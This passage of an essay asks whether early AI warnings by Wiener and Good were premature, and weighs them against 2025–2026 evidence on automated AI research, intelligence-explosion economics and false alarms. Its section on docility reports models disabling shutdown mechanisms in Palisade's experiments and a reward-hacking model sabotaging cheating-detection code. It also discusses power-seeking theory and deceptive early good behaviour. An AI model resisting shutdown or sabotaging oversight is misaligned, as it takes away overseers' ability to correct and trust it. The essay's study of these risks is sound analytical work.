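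Fewer researchers have taken up Wiener's claim about lag. Safety researchers work on a closely related problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system when checking its work properly takes too long or costs too much to do often. Amodei and colleagues warned that systems with direct control over industrial processes could do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. The difficulty comes as much from the time and expense of checking as from the machine's speed, but as Wiener described, people understand what happened too late for it to help.

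The dominance claim remains in dispute, but it has gained one partial connection to accepted knowledge. In 1960 the comparison with slavery failed because a slave has wishes of his own and Samuel's program had none. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that, in most of the simplified worlds that reinforcement learning studies, the optimal policies for most reward functions tend to seek power. This requires no wish for power, because an agent that has been switched off can collect no more reward, whatever the reward is for. But the proof concerns optimal policies, which training rarely finds. Skalse and colleagues add that nobody had yet rigorously established the further step from a slightly wrong reward function to catastrophe. Nobody has measured a curve for dominance like the one Gao's group measured for wrong purposes.

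## What connected Good's warning to accepted machine-learning knowledge?

Three of Good's claims were premature in 1965: that engineers could build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that a docile machine would tell people how to control it. For half a century, writers who took up his argument refined it but had nothing to measure. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, when AI systems became useful to the people who build them.

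### The argument before the evidence

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, calculated how fast the explosion could proceed in "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985). He assumed that computing improves faster when more researchers work on it, and that machines will join the researchers once they are as capable. A fixed yearly budget then buys more machine researchers every year, and in his equations progress becomes infinite at a definite date, which he called the "infinity point". For example, if the first doubling of ability takes four years and each doubling halves the time to the next, all the doublings together take 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 years. Solomonoff derived a speed for the explosion, which Good had only asserted would be fast, but he relied on an assumption that nobody could check.

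The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good in "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) and attacked Good's proviso that the machine be docile. He wrote that a machine like Good's would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge expected such machines to arrive between 2005 and 2030, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Like Good, he relied heavily on trends in computer hardware.

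In 2010, Chalmers stated the argument's premises explicitly. In his version, the explosion depends on whether people build the first human-level AI by an extendible method. Muehlhauser and Salamon quote his definition of such a method as one "that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Writing better software may be an extendible method, but having children is not, so Chalmers answers Bowden's objection about having children more convincingly than Good did with his guess about doubling the cost. The argument also depends on an assumption that Good had taken for granted and Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

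In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether anything like Good's thesis is true. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with having already popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for Good's idea. Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind gets when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He noted that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

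Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the same issue as a fraction, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied to making a system smarter divided by the system's resistance to improvement. An explosion requires the effort to grow faster than the resistance. Bostrom also questioned Good's proviso that the machine be docile, because a weak machine with aims of its own has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Its early good behaviour may therefore be little evidence of how it will behave later.

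By 2014, then, Good's "unquestionably" had become a condition on returns. Nobody yet knew whether the condition held.

### Measured progress towards the first machine

Good could estimate how many artificial neurons a machine might need, but he had no way to tell what a network of that size could do. Researchers now have a rough answer for the networks they build. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that ECI scores have risen by a roughly constant amount, which they estimate at 15 points, with each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

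Two trends have driven the scores up. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 on its original training measure by a factor of about 700. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By the estimate above, that gain corresponds to about twelve times the compute.

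A researcher can therefore reason from measured trends to the conclusion that more compute and better algorithms will produce more capable machines. Good lacked this kind of link. Attitudes have changed accordingly. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that building human-level AI has moved on from "far-fetched speculation" over the past decade. Their company is trying to build it, so they have an interest in the claim, but nobody at a large computer company could have written that sentence in 1965 and expected agreement.

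The link is weaker for Good's ultraintelligent machine. Tests cover only some intellectual activities, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models reach top scores within months on tests designed to stay difficult for years. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A line fitted to test scores may therefore be a poor guide to judgment or taste. The claim that people can build a machine with roughly human abilities is now connected to accepted knowledge, but the claim that they can build an ultraintelligent one is only partly connected, because it extends the trend past the range anyone has measured.

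### Systems that help to build their successors

In June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how the company uses its own AI, Claude, to develop new versions of Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts Claude's share at less than 5 percent before the first release of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

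Both figures come from counting code. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in programming would not make research eight times faster. If programming takes 50 days of a 100-day project, doing it eight times faster leaves 50 + 6.25 = 56.25 days, so the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. The remaining work then limits the project's speed, and The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become such a limit at Anthropic.

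The company also reported tests closer to design. *The Research Loop*, by Audience Intelligence, describes one in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. This is real work on building AI, but it is very easy to score because the code can be timed. Another test compared research choices made by people and Claude. Cunningham and colleagues cite Favaro and Clark's finding that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

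In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index sorts work by how much Claude is in charge, from helping a person to leading under human supervision. In August Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from about 1 percent or less in February and March. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so Claude was partly rating its own contribution. Like the June figures, the index is self-reported, and nobody outside the company could reproduce it.

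These results still support Good's design step better than anything available to him. Biologists came to believe in Mendel's units when they saw chromosomes behave as the units should. Similarly, AI researchers can now watch AI systems improve the code that trains other AI systems. This connects a weaker form of Good's step, in which machines help to design better machines, to accepted knowledge. In Good's own version, a machine does this better than any person could. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read an outside assessment of the company in November as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

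### Good's argument with new signatories

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published "What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?" They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company employees signed in a personal capacity. The researchers warn that years of AI progress might happen in months or less (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

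They describe the same loop as Good, but they also explain how a system that can outdo any one person could outdo a whole team of specialists. A company could run many copies of the system at once, so full automation might add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models.

Unlike Good, the researchers do not treat the explosion as certain. They concede that limited hardware, the difficulty of fully automating research, and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it. They worry that dangerous abilities might develop faster than society can adapt, that people might lose control of automated research, and that a small lead might give one company or state a decisive advantage. Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים*, a Hebrew news account, quotes their warning that once an explosion starts, it may become too late to act.

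Good advised building the machine early, but these researchers want governments to be able to slow it down. They propose placing auditors inside the companies and requiring regular reports on how much research is automated and how fast capabilities are improving. They also suggest limits on the pace of improvement, powers to halt high-stakes experiments, and emergency plans. In 1970 Good asked for an association to deal with the dangers, but he had no indicators for it to watch.

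Eminent signatures show that the hypothesis is respectable. They do not show that the returns are high enough.

### When does progress sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists and AI researchers, quote Good's "unquestionably" to reject it. They point out that progress could still slow under full automation of research if new ideas become hard enough to find. Ideas have usually become harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

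They test whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if nobody added people or chips. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which triples when a model can reach the same ability with a third of the training compute. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. This suggests that effort must triple each time efficiency triples just to keep progress at the same speed. For progress to sustain itself, each tripling of efficiency must therefore produce AI good enough to triple the research effort on its own.

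The condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency > 1

The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and effort have grown at the same rate. The last quantity is about 6.5, based on the measured relation between compute and ECI. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

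Cunningham and colleagues could not measure that quantity directly, so they made a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at the company later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If that gain compounded over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4.

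Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. At 9 percent a point, that raises research effort only about 1.9 times. In the simplest version of the model, where doubling the effort doubles progress, research would slow to about three fifths of its earlier speed. At 20 percent a point, effort would rise about 3.7 times and progress would speed up by more than a fifth. Both cases have a real feedback loop, but only the second sustains an acceleration. In the growth equation that nobody could fill in for Good, k is below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second.

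Even 9 percent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains are only 2 to 4 percent a point, so the loop would be roughly three to seven times too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used his own model and similarly estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The size of the shortfall depends mostly on how much one trusts people's reports of their own productivity.

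The estimate is also an average over a period when returns were rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training a model requires two procedures, each taking 10 hours, and AI can speed up only one. Making that one ten times faster cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, but even making it infinitely fast leaves 10. Progress spurts and then stalls until AI can speed up the other procedure too.

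Experiments may be a bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A million copies of an AI researcher would have to share the same chips. How much this would slow them depends on whether cleverer researchers need fewer experiments, and an attempt to measure this from past spending was inconclusive.

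In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) raises a more basic objection to the infinite curves that began with Solomonoff. He shows that capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed to go once around the loop rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation takes six months to build, and multiplies ability by 2, then 4, then 16, growth is far faster than exponential, but ability stays finite at every date. This rules out only the most extreme kind of explosion. Machines improving at that rate would still leave human intelligence far behind, and Good never said that anything would become infinite.

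### Has research already sped up?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the company again reported no sustained doubling in its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5. That report estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam argued the same month that there was no sign yet of any faster progress.

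METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

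This is much better evidence than a company's claims about itself. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The data also included models that Anthropic had not released, which helps explain why observers like Naam had seen no change. But the estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

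Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

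In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, a doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of a 15% gain per point of capability if the new model were less than about 5 points more capable, since 1.15⁵ ≈ 2. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and making employees faster does not speed up the whole company in proportion.

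On 9 November Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model did not meet the company's threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. METR thought the company might have been late, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already met the threshold.

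Doubling the pace of progress is not an intelligence explosion, however. Cunningham and colleagues' condition holds people and chips fixed, while Anthropic was adding both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a simple model that anything that makes research more productive can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. A single doubling could happen with or without self-amplification, but later measurements could distinguish the two by showing whether the pace keeps rising when spending does not.

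METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, cited in Noahpinion's summary of the debate, estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, however, points out that AI went suddenly from useless to excellent at mathematics, and he expects the same to happen in AI research.

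The explosion claim is therefore partly connected to accepted knowledge. In 1965 computer scientists had no reason to choose one value of k over another. They now know which quantities to measure, and published estimates put the loop below the threshold but getting stronger. A researcher can infer from these estimates, in a few steps, that an explosion is possible. Good's stronger claim, that an explosion would certainly follow, is still premature.

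### Does the machine accept correction?

Researchers can now test a modest version of the docility proviso by checking whether AI systems let people switch them off. In "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of easy tasks on a computer. Partway through, the models received notice that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to keep working, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. In the worst case, a model did so in 97 percent of trials.

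Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the obvious interpretation. They studied an earlier version of the experiment and attributed the models' behavior to ambiguity about which instruction took priority, finishing the tasks or allowing the shutdown. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested complied. Schlatter and colleagues also found that wording made a large difference, although odd results remained. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing directions.

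If Rajamanoharan and Nanda are right, the models had no wish to survive. That is only partly reassuring, because Good's proviso does not depend on why a machine resists. A machine that disables its off switch because it misread its orders is still not docile in the sense that matters to its operators. This behavior resembles Wiener's wrong-purpose claim more than the rebellion Vinge imagined, because the model disabled the switch to continue the task it had.

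These experiments connect the doubt in Good's proviso to accepted knowledge. Researchers can now point to trained systems that resisted correction, and can vary the instructions to find out when they do. How much danger this implies is still a matter of opinion. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and long expected a gradual and manageable transition, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but no experiment has tested his forecast.

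Good's remedy, which requires the machine to help honestly with its own supervision, has gained much less support. The closest evidence is discouraging, since the model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment sometimes tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating. The researchers caught the sabotage because they could read the code and see what was wrong with it. Palisade's researchers could likewise check whether a model had tampered with the switch. The remedy is still premature because nobody has shown how to check a machine that understands the code better than its examiners do.

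## Was it reasonable to set the warnings aside?

Computer scientists who ignored the premature parts of the two warnings did what Polanyi, Stent and Hook all recommend. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi argued that scientists must reject implausible claims, because "cranks, frauds and bunglers" would otherwise swamp their journals. He admitted that this would sometimes suppress good work for a time, but wrote that "these risks have to be taken".

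Polanyi's example was some simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire passed on energies of up to a hundred electron volts. Polanyi thought this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of fission if it were true. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but they did not believe the results or think the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi later suggested a possible explanation for the results and concluded that the physicists had apparently missed nothing.

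One success doesn't show how often this filter works, but Polanyi also defended it where it had failed him. In a 1963 article, he wrote that the rejection of his own correct theory of adsorption could not have been avoided. In a passage that Stent quotes, he held that scientists must presume any evidence against their shared view of nature to be invalid, even if they cannot explain it. But he also called the dangers of scientific authority "an unceasing menace to scientific progress" in the article's closing passage, which Jones reproduces in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*.

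Stent added that checking a premature claim is pointless even for someone with time to spare, because a positive result would still not connect to accepted knowledge. Hook thinks scientists may ignore such claims until supporting work of a different kind appears, and he leaves it to the claim's proponents to look for the connection.

Hook also describes what can happen when people act on an unconnected claim. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, insisted that HIV does not cause AIDS, which implied that costly measures against the virus were unnecessary. The South African government followed his advice, and Hook puts the avoidable deaths at more than 300,000. But Duesberg's claim was a reassurance, and the government erred both by believing it and by dismissing a well-supported warning about the virus.

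This defence covers only part of what Wiener and Good wrote. Three of Wiener's four claims were not premature, so a programmer who set them aside needs another excuse, such as that no learning program of 1960 controlled anything important. The defence also does not require everyone to ignore a claim. Polanyi wrote that professional standards must also encourage rebellion, which they do by rewarding originality. A field can reasonably presume that a claim is wrong and still leave two or three people to work on it.

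### When the ignored claim is a warning

By writing "for a time", Polanyi assumed that science can recover what it has rejected. Chemists eventually rediscovered his theory, and biologists rediscovered Mendel's. Ignoring a discovery usually just delays its acceptance, whereas ignoring a warning may lead to harm that nobody can undo. The difference is not always sharp, because a delay can also do harm. One of Hook's examples of reasonable scepticism is the response to Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who suggested that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. While the scepticism lasted, patients presumably went on receiving treatment for the wrong cause.

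Stent's argument that checking is pointless is also weaker when applied to warnings. A scientist wants to understand a result, but someone deciding whether to stop doing something may only need to know that it does harm. In 1976, for example, the American government began vaccinating the whole population against swine flu. By mid-December it had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The rate of the disease was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 among vaccinated people, and below 1 in a million among everyone else.

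Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) that the Center for Disease Control suspended the programme. Officials acted on a statistical link without waiting for an explanation, and research into the causes of the syndrome began across the country only afterwards. Nobody could have collected such statistics on ultraintelligent machines in 1965, but the case shows that checking an unconnected warning can be useful.

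Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for "Late lessons from early warnings", a European Environment Agency report on hazards that governments were slow to act on. Another chapter, *More or less precaution?*, criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. A third chapter is about whether people are confident enough that a hazard is real to start deciding what to do about it. That is a lower standard than scientific acceptance, and Polanyi's argument does not rule it out, because he was writing about what scientists should believe, publish and fund.

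### How often do warnings prove false?

A lower standard leads to more false alarms, such as the one behind the swine flu programme. The programme began after a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Doctors vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on lawsuits. By mid-December, six of the people with reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome had died. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

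False alarms can also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University notes that regulators lose credibility when they act on a false alarm. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a list by the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, reports a more muted response to scares after 1989 and suggests that the public may have heard too many.

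To learn how common false alarms are, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that someone had called false alarms. They found 88 but confirmed only four as false alarms: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of American maize. In about a third of the cases, including acid rain, the risk was real. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. The rest included alarms that regulators never acted on and cases where critics had considered only one of several risks.

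Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, since accusations of false alarm held up in only four of 88 cases, or less than 5 percent. This figure can't support their conclusion because it doesn't measure how often warnings prove false. To measure that, one would have to start from a list of warnings, including forgotten ones.

The definition also keeps the count low. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Large studies contradicted the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, but the definition excludes it because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. If every unsettled case eventually met the definition, false alarms would make up more than a third of the 88.

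Most of the cases came from just four works, including the American Council on Science and Health's list and Mazur's own book. Some of these were written to show that governments regulate too much, so their examples should have been strong. Few of the cases survived scrutiny, which suggests only that people who complain of false alarms are often wrong about particular cases.

Mazur began from warnings instead. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of his book, he took 31 public controversies of 1948–1971 that an earlier researcher had collected, and judged them in hindsight. Warnings that reached the press from scientists working in the ordinary way at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. This favours Wiener and Good, who both published in respectable places during those years. But Mazur's cases were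 disputes over health risks, so they are a poor guide to how likely machines are to design better machines.

### What an inquiry is worth

Even a warning that is probably false may deserve an inquiry if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inquiry costs 1, that the danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and that the loss would be 5,000. The expected loss is 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5, so an inquiry that could prevent the whole loss would be worth five times its cost. To break even, the inquiry would have to prevent 20 percent of the loss. If an early inquiry could prevent only 1 percent, its expected benefit would be 0.05, a twentieth of its cost.

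The value of an early inquiry depends on how much it adds to a later one. If researchers who started in 2015 could prevent 60 percent of the loss, and researchers who started in 1965 could prevent 65 percent, the early start is worth only 5 percent of 5, or 0.25. Waiting would then be the better choice, even though the danger is worth studying eventually.

As Good pointed out in 1970, a larger loss changes the result. If the loss in the example is 5 million, an inquiry that prevents 1 percent of it is worth 50. But anyone can claim that a disaster would be enormous, so a field that followed this arithmetic alone would spend its time on the most extravagant claims. The chance of 1 in 1,000 is also a guess. When a claim has no connection to accepted knowledge, nobody can use that knowledge to estimate its likelihood.

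It is easier to discuss how much of the loss an inquiry could prevent, because someone has to say what the inquiry would involve. Whether it was reasonable to set the warnings aside therefore depends largely on what researchers could usefully have done in the 1960s.

### What could anyone have done in the 1960s?

Polanyi gave a reason to expect little foresight about how a scientific theory will be used. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on the BBC's *Brains Trust*, where someone asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi added that when Einstein began his work, scientists still had to make a dozen or more major discoveries before anyone could use relativity in this way.

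The broadcast is weak evidence, since other scientists were already building the bomb in secret. Polanyi's point about Einstein's starting position is stronger, and it applies to Good. Someone who set out in 1965 to keep an ultraintelligent machine docile would have had to guess how it worked. Methods for controlling the machine Good imagined might have been useless for a language model. Polanyi also thought that a scientist who takes on a problem that is too hard wastes his abilities entirely. Poor early work might even have given the subject a bad name, as happened to Polanyi's theory of adsorption.

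The case for starting early is much stronger for Wiener's wrong-purpose claim. Some of the later theory needed no computer. An operations researcher could have worked out with a pencil why a robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic might neglect the kitchen. The proof that an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage relies on scarce resources and diminishing returns, which were familiar to economists like McKean. Samuel could have tested Wiener's claim by training his checkers program on a poor proxy for winning, but he answered him with arguments instead.

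Researchers could also have begun collecting cases. When a program evolved a radio instead of a clock in 2002, there was no established collection to add the case to. Failures that programmers fixed and forgot are harder to recover later than experiments are to repeat. Teachers could have warned students that a program's score may differ from its purpose, before the field got used to assuming that better optimisation is better for people.

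A sceptic can reply that none of this would have prevented much. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2016 and had examples, theorems and measured curves within about six years, so a start in the 1960s might have saved only those six years. They matter little if dangerous machines are still decades away, but they could matter a great deal if AI has begun to speed up its own development, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests.

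An early inquiry into Good's explosion claim would have produced equations with no numbers to put in them. An association like the one he wanted would probably have lost credibility when his forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 failed.

Computer scientists were reasonable not to start a research programme on the intelligence explosion or on machine dominance. Their failure to make even a small effort on the problem of machines given wrong purposes is harder to excuse, because the first experiments would have taken only a few nights of machine time and the reasoning was already in print.

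### A record of unconnected warnings

Between ignoring a premature warning and paying for research on it, a field could write the warning down and state in advance which finding would connect it to accepted knowledge, much as Plass did for carbon dioxide in 1956. For the claims that were premature in the 1960s, a record might have looked like this:

| Claim | Finding to watch for | What researchers later found |
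|---|---|---|
| Machines come to dominate people | A reason why a program with no wishes would seek control | A 2021 proof that, in most simplified worlds, the best policies for most goals tend to seek power |
| An intelligence explosion follows | A measurement of how far better machines speed up the design of machines | Rough estimates in 2026, mostly too low for progress to sustain itself |
| The machine is docile | A test of whether a trained machine lets people switch it off | Mixed results from 2025, which depend on the wording of the instructions |

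The middle column benefits from hindsight, and its entries would have been vaguer in 1965. Still, having to name a finding would have kept out many of the claims that Polanyi feared, such as extrasensory perception, whose believers could not have named one. The requirement would also have given Wiener and Good a reason to look for the connection themselves, as Hook asks proponents to do.

Polanyi's experience suggests that such a list could easily be useless. In 1945 a government committee asked the Royal Society to identify subjects that British universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody told Polanyi about this, though he was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. A record of warnings would need someone whose job was to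 compare new results with it. Such a person might have shown Noddack's paper on uranium to Szilard.

The finding also has to come early enough to act on. At a meeting in March 1976, one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have avoided the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, since the signs never came. By some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control rejected the idea because people would fall ill before the vaccine could reach them. He had grounds for concern, because in the 1957 epidemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.
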